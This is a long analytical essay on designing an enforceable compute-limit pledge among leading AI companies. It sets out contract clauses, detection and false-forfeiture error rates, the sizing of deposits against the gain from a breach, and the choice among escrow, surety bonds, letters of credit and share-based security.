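| Quantity measured | From the first day of the term, the Company shall not use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model unless the Evaluator has certified that its previous model passed the tests in Schedule 1. |
| Evidence | The Company shall list every data centre in which it owns or rents chips, whatever their use, and give the Evaluator monthly chip logs and electricity readings for each. It shall file the planned size of each run before the run reaches 10²⁶ operations. |
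| Notice | If the Evaluator estimates that a model has exceeded the limit, it shall send the Company its figures within five days. The Company shall stop the run at once and may reply within ten days. The Evaluator shall then inspect the site. |
| Time to cure | The Company may supply a missing record or filing within ten days of notice. It may not cure a breach of the limit or the omission of a data centre. |
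| Exceptions | The limit does not apply to training that a government orders in writing. If the Evaluator has had full access for 90 days without deciding, the substitute named in Schedule 2 shall decide within 30 days. |
| Expiry | The term ends after six months. A run begun during the term remains subject to the limit for another 90 days. The Custodian then returns the security unless a notice is outstanding. |

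The definitions matter as much as the clauses. "Previous model" should mean the model that has used the most of the company's computation so far, released or not. Otherwise a company could submit a small, harmless model for testing. The count of computation should include every stage of training, the generation of training data by other models, and all work on rented chips.

The draft doesn't rely on the word "start", because a large run looks much like a small one on its first day. A company with 200,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day. It would have to file its plan by the sixth day and would exceed the limit on the 58th. If the pledge lapsed after six months, the company could start a run in the last eight weeks and not exceed the limit before the pledge ended. The extra 90 days prevent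 this. A company could still train slowly enough to stay under the limit until those 90 days ended, but it would lose much of its head start.

The duty to stop during a dispute matters for the same reason. At that speed, ten days of argument would add another sixth of the limit. Because a company cannot give back what it has learned, the draft allows time to cure only paperwork breaches. If the company still withholds its logs after ten days, it should lose as much as it would for the breach that the logs might reveal. Otherwise it would lose less by destroying them.

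Each exception depends on a document or date that an outsider can check, whereas xAI's depended on the company's own view of the benefits. The evaluator's deadline helps the company whose chips stand idle in the third month, because it would wait at most 120 days after giving full access. If the clause simply let a company start training after 90 days, a company would gain by obstructing its evaluator.

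### Missed breaches and false forfeitures

The evaluator has to estimate computation from the number of chips, their speed, the share of their capacity in use and how long they ran. If it assumes that the chips ran at 50% of capacity when they ran at 40%, its estimate will be 25% too high. Electricity readings help check the logs, but they don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

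Suppose the evaluator's estimates are normally distributed around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 10% of the limit. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within that distance of the true figure. The companies still have to decide how high an estimate must be before the custodian pays out.

| Custodian pays if the estimate exceeds | Chance that a company at 90% of the limit loses its deposit | Chance of missing a breach at 110% | Chance of missing a breach at 130% |
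|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the limit | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 110% of the limit | 2.3% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 120% of the limit | 0.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold protects honest companies but lets more breaches through. At the lowest threshold, if all three companies kept the pledge and trained at 90% of the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one lost its deposit. At the middle threshold, that chance falls to about 7%, but a company that exceeds the limit by 10% escapes the penalty half the time.

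Even a small error rate matters if most companies are honest. Suppose one company in ten breaches the pledge at 130% of the limit and the rest stay at 90%. With the middle threshold, about one forfeiture in six would penalize a company that had kept the pledge.

Alaga and Schuett face a similar problem with their danger threshold. They want it to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models. How far the three companies should favour one error over the other depends partly on how much each would harm them.

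Better measurement reduces both errors. If the standard deviation fell to 5% of the limit, the middle threshold would result in a wrongful penalty for a company at 90% of the limit, or a missed breach at 130%, in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

A second check also helps, so under the draft an estimate above the limit leads to an inspection before any payment. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 2% of honest companies and miss 5% of breaches, and their errors are unrelated to those in the estimate. The company at 90% would then lose its deposit only 0.3% of the time, while a breach at 130% would escape about 5% of the time and one at 110% about 20%. The improvement would be smaller if the inspectors relied on the same company logs as the estimate.

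None of these calculations covers a run at a site the evaluator doesn't know about. The duty to list every data centre helps, because an unlisted one is a breach whatever its chips are used for. An employee could reveal an unlisted site without knowing how large the run was. Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme through which staff could report to a trusted party.

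## Setting the sum against the gain from breaking the pledge

Once the three companies have a trigger that an outsider can check, they can decide how much a breach should cost. If the deposit is too small, cheating is still profitable. If it is too large, even a company that means to keep its word won't sign, because it can't use the money while it is on deposit and could lose it through somebody else's mistake.

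### The smallest useful deposit and the largest acceptable one

Suppose a company deposits a sum D. Breaking the pledge brings it a gain G, but there is a chance q that the evaluator proves the breach and the custodian pays the money away. On average, a company that cheats ends up with G − qD. A company that keeps the pledge forgoes the gain and still faces a chance f of false forfeiture, so on average it ends up with −fD. Keeping the pledge is at least as good as breaking it if

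(q − f)D ≥ G

The smallest deposit that deters a breach is therefore G/(q − f). For the households at the well, with q at one-half and f at zero, this gives the €60 calculated earlier. Gerber and Wichardt's threshold is the same condition with perfect detection and no errors. False forfeitures raise the required deposit, because a company that may lose its money anyway has less to lose by cheating. If the evaluator were as likely to accuse an honest company as a cheat, q would equal f and no deposit would deter anyone.

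Before signing, the company also compares the agreement with having no agreement at all. Let V be what a kept agreement is worth to it, meaning the benefit of its rivals' restraint minus the cost of its own. Against V it has to set the risk of false forfeiture, which costs fD on average, and the cost of locking up the money. If locking up one dollar costs k a year and the pledge lasts T years, that second cost is kTD. The company joins only if

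V ≥ (f + kT)D

The rate k is the return the company could earn on the money minus the interest the custodian pays on it. If the company's investors expect 12% and the deposit earns 4%, k is 8%. A bank guarantee would leave the cash with the company and replace kT with a fee.

The deposit must therefore lie between G/(q − f) and V/(f + kT). No deposit meets both limits if the agreement is worth too little to the company or if the evaluator misses too many breaches. Both limits assume that a company cares only about average results. A board that especially fears a very large loss would be easier to deter from breaking the pledge but harder to persuade to sign it.

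### Three worked cases

The figures in these cases are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculations work. In each case, q is 0.7, f is 0.05, k is 0.08 and T is half a year. The deposit must then be at least G/0.65, or about 1.5 times the gain from breach, and a kept agreement must be worth at least 9% of the deposit.

| Breach | Assumed gain G | Smallest deposit D | Least value V of the agreement |
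|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an evaluator | $0.1bn | $0.15bn | $0.014bn |
| Six months of extra sales | $3.5bn | $5.4bn | $0.49bn |
| A lasting lead | $140bn | $215bn | $19bn |

A value of 0.7 for q is lower than the 95% detection rate calculated earlier for a run at 130% of the limit, because detection is only one step. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the run takes place at a site the evaluator knows about, a 95% chance that the estimate and the inspection then catch it, and a 92% chance that the adjudicator upholds the finding and the custodian pays. Their product is about 0.7. The 5% chance of false forfeiture is higher than the 0.3% calculated earlier because it also allows for disputes over missing records and mistakes by the adjudicator.

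**Refusing an evaluator.** A company that shuts out its evaluator for a while might save staff time or release a model a few days early. Under the assumptions below about extra sales, five days of additional profit comes to about $0.1 billion. The evaluator would notice a refusal at once, so q could be 0.95, which would lower the deposit to about $0.11 billion. But if a company refused access to hide a forbidden run, the refusal would be worth as much to it as the run. The contract could charge the small sum for a missed deadline and the full sum if the company still refuses ten days later.

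**Six months of extra sales.** If a company with annual revenue of $70 billion sells 20% more for six months and keeps half of the extra revenue as profit, it gains $3.5 billion. News reports in September put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at about $70 billion, but Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put it at $50 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* traced the error to investors who had tried to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, which includes sales through cloud partners. The $70 billion figure now fits Anthropic better, since Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. At OpenAI's rate of $50 billion, the gain would fall to $2.5 billion and the deposit to about $3.8 billion.

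The 50% margin roughly matches Anthropic's accounts. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and almost $9 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, which leaves a margin of about 45%. The margin on extra sales could be higher, since Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted computing capacity whether it uses it or not. If it could serve all the new customers with chips it had already paid for, nearly all the extra revenue would be profit and the deposit would have to be about $10.8 billion.

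The 20% increase is harder to check. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. Many of those customers would presumably have kept using an older model without a new one, so the share that depends on a new release must be smaller. Even if the whole 80% depended on a new release, the gain would be $14 billion and the deposit about $21.5 billion.

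In the running example, the company whose chips stand idle in the third month would gain only two months by starting early. At the same rate, those two months are worth about $1.2 billion, so the deposit would need to be $1.8 billion. Most of that income would arrive after the pledge had ended, because training takes months, but the companies still have to count it.

**A lasting lead.** Here the breach puts the company permanently ahead and raises its value by 10%. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price in November and about $2 trillion after a day of trading. At these values, a 10% gain requires a deposit of $192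 billion for OpenAI and up to $308 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's required deposit rose by $77 billion in one day, so a contract that ties the deposit to a company's value has to name the valuation date.

### What a kept agreement has to be worth

A company worth $1.4 trillion would recover the $0.49 billion cost of joining if the agreement cut the chance of a disaster destroying the company by 0.035 percentage points. With the $215 billion deposit, the agreement would have to cut that chance by about 1.4 percentage points. Neither figure includes whatever the company loses by holding back.

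Some evidence suggests that AI companies value their rivals' restraint. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions could make it slower to improve its models than less careful rivals, according to TechCentral.ie. A joint pledge would reduce that disadvantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

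Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks. If a six-month delay costs $3.5 billion, a six-week delay costs about $0.8 billion. The company was apparently willing to accept roughly that cost with no promise from its rivals in return, so $0.49 billion for a binding agreement looks affordable. The comparison fails if Anthropic would have been late anyway, which outsiders cannot rule out.

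The cost of joining also depends on how long the custodian holds the money. The extra 90 days in the draft contract make T about three-quarters of a year, so the agreement has to be worth about $0.59 billion instead of $0.49 billion.

### How much detection matters

If the other assumptions stay the same, the deposit depends heavily on the chance that a breach is proved and paid.

| Chance q | Deposit for refusing an evaluator | Deposit for extra sales | Deposit for a lasting lead | Least V as a share of G |
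|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.12bn | $4.1bn | $165bn | 11% |
| 0.7 | $0.15bn | $5.4bn | $215bn | 14% |
| 0.5 | $0.22bn | $7.8bn | $311bn | 20% |
| 0.3 | $0.40bn | $14bn | $560bn | 36% |
| 0.1 | $2.0bn | $70bn | $2,800bn | 180% |

If the evaluator proves only one breach in ten, a company has to deposit a full year's revenue to deter a breach that would bring six months of extra sales. To deter a breach that would bring a lasting lead, the deposit would have to be twice the company's value. An agreement would also have to be worth 1.8 times as much as the gain from breaking it, so hardly any company would sign.

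Better detection reduces the deposit most where detection is poor. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the deposit against extra sales by $6.2 billion, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 saves only $1.3 billion. At a cost of 9% of the deposit, the first improvement would save each company about $0.56 billion, so the three together could spend up to $1.7 billion on inspections without losing money.

If the rate of false forfeitures, f, falls from 5% to the 0.3% calculated earlier, the deposit against extra sales drops only from $5.4 billion to $5.0 billion. But the minimum value that the agreement must have falls by more than half, from $0.49 billion to $0.22 billion. Companies that worry about signing should therefore care most about the rate of false forfeitures.

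The companies can't choose q and f separately, because both depend on how high an estimate of computation must be for the custodian to pay. The next table uses the earlier error rates for an evaluator whose estimates have a standard deviation of 10% of the limit. In this example, the evaluator knows every site and the custodian pays without an inspection. The honest company trains at 90% of the limit, while the cheat trains at 130% and gains $3.5 billion.

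| Custodian pays if the estimate exceeds | False forfeiture f | Detection q | Smallest deposit | Least V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the limit | 15.9% | 99.9% | $4.2bn | $0.83bn |
| 110% of the limit | 2.3% | 97.7% | $3.7bn | $0.23bn |
| 120% of the limit | 0.1% | 84.1% | $4.2bn | $0.17bn |

On these figures, the middle threshold of 110% is the best of the three. The strictest threshold catches nearly every cheat, but it makes joining almost five times as expensive as the most lenient one, 120%. The most lenient threshold looks best for honest companies only if smaller breaches are ignored. Suppose a run at 110% of the limit brings a third of the gain from the larger breach. With a threshold of 120%, the evaluator would catch it only 16% of the time, and deterring it would take a deposit of $7.4 billion. With a threshold of 110%, the $3.7 billion deposit that deters the larger breach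 is more than enough to deter the smaller one.

A contract also needs different sums for different breaches. If a company lost its whole deposit for refusing one interview, it would have no deposit left to deter it from starting the forbidden run. Each company could deposit enough to cover the worst breach, and the contract could list how much it would lose for each lesser one.

### What the companies could afford

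Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, according to Mint, and its IPO raised about $79.4 billion more. The total is about $211 billion, not counting what it has earned and spent since June. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* counts a $26 billion private placement as part of the offering. But the 980 million shares sold at $83 account for all of the $81.3 billion, so the placement may have raised a further $26 billion.

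Anthropic could easily deposit $5.4 billion from these reserves, but a $215 billion deposit would use up all of them. The company also needs this money for computing capacity. It has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for it over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts.

OpenAI could less easily afford the deposit. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company will burn another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), is on track to exhaust that money by 2028. A deposit of $5.4 billion equals about six weeks of its expected cash burn this year. OpenAI would get the deposit back if it kept the pledge,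 but it might have to raise capital in the meantime, and the latest funding round showed that investors had become more cautious.

Alphabet, which owns Google, is far more profitable but spends more cash than its operations bring in. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $127.6 billion and net income of $26.2 billion (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026)). Its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes during the quarter. At that rate of capital spending, $5.4 billion pays for about ten days. The company plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027 (TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026)).

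Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a 20% increase in its total sales would greatly overstate what it could gain from a better model. Its deposit should depend on its AI sales.

Locking money up may cost more than the assumed 8% a year, because many companies need capital at once. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and the total later rose to $86 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. SpaceX has since signed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, and Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026)).

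| Company | Available or planned money | $5.4bn deposit | $215bn deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $211bn in June reserves and IPO proceeds | 2.6% | 102% |
| OpenAI | $122bn raised in March | 4.4% | 176% |
| Alphabet | $200bn of capital spending planned for 2026 | 2.7% | 108% |
| SpaceX | $86bn raised in its listing | 6.3% | 250% |

If three companies each deposited $215 billion, a custodian would hold about $645 billion, nearly eight times as much as Anthropic's record IPO raised.

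Companies have promised billions of dollars in merger break fees, which compensate one side if the other fails to complete the deal. In 2013 Verizon agreed to buy Vodafone's share of their joint mobile business for $130 billion and promised Vodafone $10 billion, one of the largest break fees on record, if it could not finance the purchase. AT&T promised Deutsche Telekom $3 billion in cash, plus radio spectrum and a roaming agreement, if its purchase of T-Mobile USA fell through. US authorities opposed that deal, and in 2011 AT&T abandoned it and paid the fee.

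A deposit of $5.4 billion is therefore within the range that large companies have accepted, but $215 billion is more than 20 times what Verizon promised. Break fees can also be smaller relative to what is at stake, because everyone can see whether a merger has gone through. If q is close to one and f is close to zero, the sum doesn't need to exceed the gain from walking away. It is also uncertain whether a court would enforce a payment of $215 billion.

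### Whether any sum is large enough

Some people expect AI to be a winner-takes-all market, in which the first company to reach some level of capability captures nearly everything. If they are right, a company might give up any deposit to get there first. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus supports this worry. He says the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, which he calls "closing the loop", and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

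The possible prize is also much larger than today's valuations. In its prospectus, Anthropic effectively put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. If a lasting lead were worth even 1% of that, the gain would be $400 billion and the deposit would need to be about $615 billion.

The deposit has to offset only what a breach adds to a company's expected winnings, because the company might win without breaking the pledge and might still lose after breaking it. Suppose three equally strong companies compete for a prize of $4.2 trillion. Each has a one-in-three chance, so each is worth $1.4 trillion. An early training run that raises one company's chance to 36.7% is then worth $140 billion, which is the gain assumed for a lasting lead. If the run raises the chance by only one percentage point, the gain is $42 billion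 and the required deposit is about $65 billion.

This reply fails if a few months' head start raises a company's chance of winning by too much. By the same arithmetic, an early run that raised the chance from one in three to one in two would be worth $700 billion, and the deposit would have to exceed $1 trillion.

Leads have been short so far. TechCentral.ie reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by about four months on average, a figure it takes from the research institute Epoch AI. This record suggests that a two-month lead is worth some extra sales and little more. It is weaker evidence about the future, because people who expect a single winner think leads will start to last once AI systems do most of the work of improving their successors.

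#### When the company has too little to lose

A company can't deposit more than it owns or can raise. With $211 billion at stake, q at 0.7 and f at 0.05, Anthropic could remove its incentive to commit any breach worth less than $137 billion. To deter more valuable breaches, it would need to borrow or pledge other assets.

Limited liability adds to the difficulty because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, however much harm the company does. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could cause so much harm that it might be unable to get insurance to cover the damages. Its owners would therefore bear only part of the losses from a reckless run but could keep all of the profit, which makes the gain from breach larger for them than for society. A company that expects to go bankrupt unless it catches up has even less reason to protect its deposit, because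 its creditors would get the money anyway.

These points limit what a deposit can do, though it still works better than a fine, which a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. The people who decide whether to break the pledge may also lose a lot of their own wealth. Anthropic's seven founders control most shareholder votes, and before the listing each held more than 200 million shares, worth over $16 billion at the IPO price. If the company lost a $215 billion deposit while it was worth $1.5 trillion, each founder's stake would fall in value by more than $2 billion.

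#### When money no longer matters

A more radical objection is that money could stop mattering once a company gains a decisive lead. OpenAI long warned its investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AI as capable as people. A company that expected to control the most powerful technology in history might not care about losing a deposit of any size.

The compliance condition can include this possibility. Let s be the chance that the breach succeeds so completely that the deposit no longer matters to the company. The deposit then deters a breach only if ((1 − s)q − f)D ≥ G. If the gain stays at $140 billion, the required deposit rises from $215 billion to $241 billion when s is 10%, and to $467 billion when s is 50%. A large enough deposit can still deter the breach unless the company is more than about 93% sure of such a success.

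An optimistic company would also put G well above $140 billion, so these figures understate the problem. Still, the calculation shows that a small chance of decisive success doesn't make deposits useless. Quick payment also helps, because if the adjudicator decides within weeks of the evaluator's notice, the company loses its money long before the new model could transform the economy.

#### How rivals reduce the gain

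Once the other two companies learn of the breach, they have no reason to keep waiting. If their chips and data are ready, they can start their own runs, and the cheat keeps only the head start it gained before they found out.

Suppose the other companies respond after two months whenever the evaluator proves a breach. The cheating company then gets two months of extra sales, worth about $1.2 billion, in 70% of cases and the full $3.5 billion in the other 30%. Its average gain falls to about $1.9 billion, and the smallest deposit needed to deter cheating falls from $5.4 billion to $2.9 billion. If a quick response reduced the value of a lasting lead in the same proportion, the deposit needed to deter cheating for such a lead would fall from $215 billion to about $115 billion.

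This help has a drawback, because the rivals respond by racing, which the pledge was meant to prevent. Their response may also come too late, as retaliation did in the race model.

An order to stop the run reduces the gain from breaking the pledge without starting a race. At the speed assumed earlier, a company reaches the compute limit on the 58th day of training. If it has to stop soon afterwards and may not use the unfinished model, it gains little besides experience. On the assumptions used here, each $1 billion cut from the gain lowers the required deposit by about $1.5 billion. If a company expects a run to be decisive, control over its chips would therefore achieve more than any deposit it could afford.

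## Choosing the form of security

Each of the three companies can put $5.4 billion at risk, the sum calculated for six months of extra sales, without handing over that much in cash. A bank or an insurer could promise the money for a fee, or the company could agree to pay if it breaks the pledge. These options differ in how much money the company ties up and how it could hold back payment after a breach.

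| Form | What the company hands over | What happens on an alleged breach | Who can delay payment | Usual cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | The full sum | The custodian pays when it has the documents the contract requires | The company, if payment needs its signature; a court | The return the cash could have earned, plus small fees | Whatever the company can spare |
| Performance bond | A premium and a promise to repay the surety | The surety investigates, then pays or refuses | The surety, the company and a court | About 0.5% to 3% of the sum | Under $1 billion for many large insurers, more if several share it |
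| Standby letter of credit | A fee and a promise to repay the bank | The bank checks the documents and pays | A court, on evidence of fraud | About 1% to 2% a year for a company with sound credit | At least $5 billion from a group of banks |
| Promise to pay liquidated damages | Nothing | The rivals sue or go to arbitration, then collect | The company, at every stage | Nothing in advance | Whatever the company can pay when the case ends |

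The fee ranges are rules of thumb from construction and corporate lending. An AI pledge would be an unfamiliar risk, so a bank or insurer might well charge more.

### Cash in escrow

A tax dispute produced one of the largest escrow funds on record. In August 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover what it considered illegal state aid from Apple. Ireland and Apple both appealed, and they agreed to keep the money in escrow until the courts had decided. Apple paid in €14.3 billion, roughly what three AI companies would deposit in total at $5.4 billion each.

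The fund cost €3.9 million to set up (The Irish Times, *Ireland’s Apple escrow account cost €3.9m to set up*) and €42 million to run over its seven years, or about 0.04% of its value a year (Comptroller and Auditor General, *Winding up of the Ireland Apple escrow fund*). Both sums are tiny compared with the return Apple could have earned on the money in the fund.

Market movements affected the fund more than fees did. Although the fund could hold only cash and highly rated bonds, it lost €172 million between 2018 and 2021, when interest rates were negative. It lost another €253 million in 2022, when rates rose and bond prices fell, and later gained €881 million. A deposit that shrinks by 3% may no longer be large enough to deter a breach, so the AI companies' custodian should hold only overnight deposits and short-term government bills. The contract could also require each company to make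 up any loss.

The type of investment also affects how quickly money can be withdrawn. The EU's Court of Justice gave its final judgment in September 2024, when about 45% of the fund was still in securities. Because these matured at different times, Ireland needed seven months to withdraw everything.

The fund was also slow to start. Apple paid into it almost two years after the Commission's order, between May and September 2018 according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Ireland Apple escrow fund*. An official statement in ITPro's *Apple hands over €14.3 billion in back taxes to Ireland* attributed the delay to the time needed to build the legal framework. A delay that long would outlast a six-month pledge, so the companies would need to settle the escrow terms before the pledge begins.

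The most important of those terms specifies whose signature releases the money. Escrow agreements often require instructions signed by both sides, or a final court order, before the custodian can pay. Under such a clause, a company that broke its pledge could delay payment for years by refusing to sign. A custodian that receives conflicting instructions can also hand the money to a court and leave the parties to argue there. The AI companies could prevent a refusal to sign from blocking payment, and make a handover to a court less likely, by making the adjudicator's signed decision sufficient to release the money.

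### How a surety and a bank respond to a claim

A surety, usually an insurer, promises two of the companies that it will pay them up to a fixed sum if the third breaks the pledge. The third company pays a premium and agrees to repay whatever the surety pays out, so a breach still costs that company the full payout as long as it is solvent.

The surety's liability depends on the company's, so the surety can usually raise the company's defences, for example that the evaluator sent its notice late or that a rival had already broken the pledge. It can also investigate before paying. In construction, the client typically has to declare the contractor in default, and the surety may then finance the work, hire another builder or deny the claim.

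When a builder defaults, the surety behind a performance bond can finish the work, but a broken AI pledge leaves no comparable work to finish. An ordinary performance bond also covers only the client's actual loss, up to a stated sum, and an AI company's rivals would struggle to show how much they had lost from its breach. The three companies would therefore need a bond that pays the full sum on breach.

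A bank that issues a letter of credit has a separate duty to compare the documents it receives with those the letter requires and to pay if they match, whatever the parties are arguing about. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code gives it at most seven business days to do so. If the company insists that the evaluator has miscounted its chips, the bank still pays, and the company has to sue to get the money back.

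Fraud is the narrow exception. In 1941 a New York court accepted that a bank could refuse to pay a seller who had allegedly shipped crates of cow hair and rubbish instead of bristles, even though the paperwork looked correct. The exception might apply if a rival had forged or bought an evaluator's certificate, but it would not apply if the evaluator had made an honest mistake.

This makes a letter of credit the stronger threat, but the surety's caution has some value for companies that intend to keep their word. Suppose a surety's defences cut the chance that a proven breach leads to payment from 92% to 70%, while its investigation cuts false forfeitures from 5% to 2%. With the other assumptions unchanged, q, the overall chance that a breach costs the company its money, falls from 0.7 to about 0.53, and the bond has to rise from $5.4 billion to $6.8 billion. If the premium is 2% a year for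 nine months (the six-month term plus the extra 90 days), an agreement needs to be worth about $0.24 billion to a company for it to join, compared with $0.31 billion with a letter of credit at 1% a year.

The bond loses this advantage if the surety investigates for so long that the company can profit from its new model first. The parties can reduce the difference between the two forms through the bond's wording. A surety can agree in advance to accept the adjudicator's decision, and some guarantors issue bonds payable on demand, which work much like letters of credit.

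### How much the market can carry

The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service publishes a per-bond limit for each insurer that guarantees obligations to the federal government. The limit equals a tenth of the insurer's capital and surplus, a rule that the Federal Register (2022) calls the "10 percent limitation". Private companies don't have to follow it, but it is a useful guide to how much one insurer can safely risk on one customer.

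| Insurer | Limit per bond, July 2024 | Share of a $5.4bn bond |
|---|---|---|
| National Indemnity | $21.9bn | 406% |
| State Farm Fire and Casualty | $2.3bn | 43% |
| Travelers Casualty and Surety | $0.81bn | 15% |
| Zurich American | $0.53bn | 10% |

These limits come from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *List of Certified Companies* (2024). Berkshire Hathaway's National Indemnity could write a $5.4 billion bond alone within its limit, though an insurer may want to risk far less than the rules allow. Without it, the bond would require seven insurers with limits like Travelers', or eleven with limits like Zurich American's.

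A $215 billion bond against a lasting lead would nearly equal National Indemnity's entire capital and surplus. Insurers can share a bond, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Department Circular 570* (2026) allows an insurer to exceed its limit if it protects the excess through co-insurance, reinsurance or another approved method. But each insurer that joins has to be satisfied with the trigger and the company's finances, and several insurers may take longer than one to agree on a claim.

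Banks have already guaranteed about $5 billion by letter of credit. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed and had to guarantee that the plaintiffs would get their money if it lost. In a 2009 partial dissent in *The Exxon Valdez v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, Judge Kleinfeld describes how several banks provided this guarantee with an irrevocable letter of credit, apparently because the sum was too large for one bank. Adjusted for inflation, that sum would be about $10 billion today.

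Exxon paid the banks $60.6 million. Over the 12 years from the 1996 judgment to the Supreme Court's decision in 2008, that is about 0.1% of $5 billion a year. The true rate was somewhat higher, because Exxon amended the security each time the courts changed the award, but it was still very low. Exxon was one of the most creditworthy companies in the world, so an AI company that loses money each quarter can't expect similar terms.

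Even big companies can have trouble obtaining bonds for larger sums. After Pennzoil won a judgment of more than $10 billion against it in 1985, Texaco said it couldn't obtain a bond for that amount, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Letters of credit are also limited, because a US national bank can generally commit no more than 15% of its capital to one customer without collateral. The largest banks have the $36 billion of capital needed to issue a $5.4 billion letter of credit alone under that limit, but a $215 billion letter would require $1.4 trillion.

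A company may also have to pay for two instruments to back one pledge. In a case Judge Noonan decided in 1989, a land company appealing a verdict of over $4 million obtained a $5.3 million bond and secured it with a letter of credit. A surety that doubts an AI company's finances could ask for a letter of credit too, and the company would then pay both the surety's premium and the bank's fee.

### A promise with nothing set aside

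The cheapest choice is a clause requiring a company in breach to pay its rivals $5.4 billion. Most of the Austrian cartel contracts relied on promised fines of this kind. The pledging company keeps its cash and pays no fee, and the parties can set any sum. But after a breach, its rivals have to win their case and then collect the money.

The Exxon litigation shows how long a company can contest a large sum. The jury reached its verdict in 1994, but Exxon did not make its first payment of punitive damages until September 2008, according to Faegre Drinker's *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Litigation Update* (2010). By then the Supreme Court had cut the award to $507.5 million. Even a regulator may wait years for payment. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017, and Google paid in 2024 (Google's *Commitments and Contingencies*). The Commission generally accepts a bank guarantee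 while a company appeals. The guarantee protects the Commission against non-payment but not delay.

Delay weakens a penalty even if the company eventually pays with interest. Suppose an AI company's investors expect a return of 12% a year and a court adds interest at 5.9%, the rate in the Exxon case. Paying a $5.4 billion penalty 12 years late would then cost the company about as much as paying $2.8 billion immediately. To deter a breach as strongly as an immediate payment of $5.4 billion, the penalty in the contract would have to be about $10.6 billion.

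Security alone doesn't ensure quick payment. Exxon's letter of credit guaranteed the money from the start, but the court clerk could draw on it only by signing a form with a court order attached. The plaintiffs therefore had to wait for the appeals to end. If the AI companies want quick payment, their letter of credit should require a document that the adjudicator can produce in weeks.

### Security that grows with the stakes

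A fixed sum becomes too small if the prize turns out larger than the companies expected when they signed. Shares and a claim on future revenue become more valuable as a company succeeds. Losing computing capacity removes some of the head start a company gains by breaking its pledge.

#### Shares and warrants

Each company could provide security without tying up cash by issuing new shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. New shares would go to the custodian, which would return them when the pledge ends or release them if the company breaches it. Warrants would be almost as good as shares if the price were one cent and the holder could use them only after the adjudicator found a breach.

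Let x be the fraction of the company that passes to the payee on breach, and let g be the proportion by which a breach raises the company's value. If the company is worth W, its existing shareholders can expect to keep W(1 − fx) by honouring the pledge and W(1 + g)(1 − qx) by breaking it. Honouring the pledge is at least as good for them if

x ≥ g/(q(1 + g) − f)

For a company worth $1.4 trillion, with q at 0.7 and f at 0.05, cash and shares compare as follows.

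| Rise in value from a breach | Cash deposit needed | Fraction of the company needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $215bn | 14% |
| 50% | $1,077bn | 50% |
| 100% | $2,154bn | 74% |

If a breach would raise the company's value by 10%, the shares needed are worth about $194 billion at the price before the breach, compared with $215 billion in cash. The difference is much greater when the gain is larger. A company could conceivably pledge half its shares, but it couldn't deposit $1 trillion. But if a breach would more than triple the company's value (a rise of about 217% on these assumptions), even the threat of losing the whole company wouldn't deter a breach, because three in ten breaches go unpunished.

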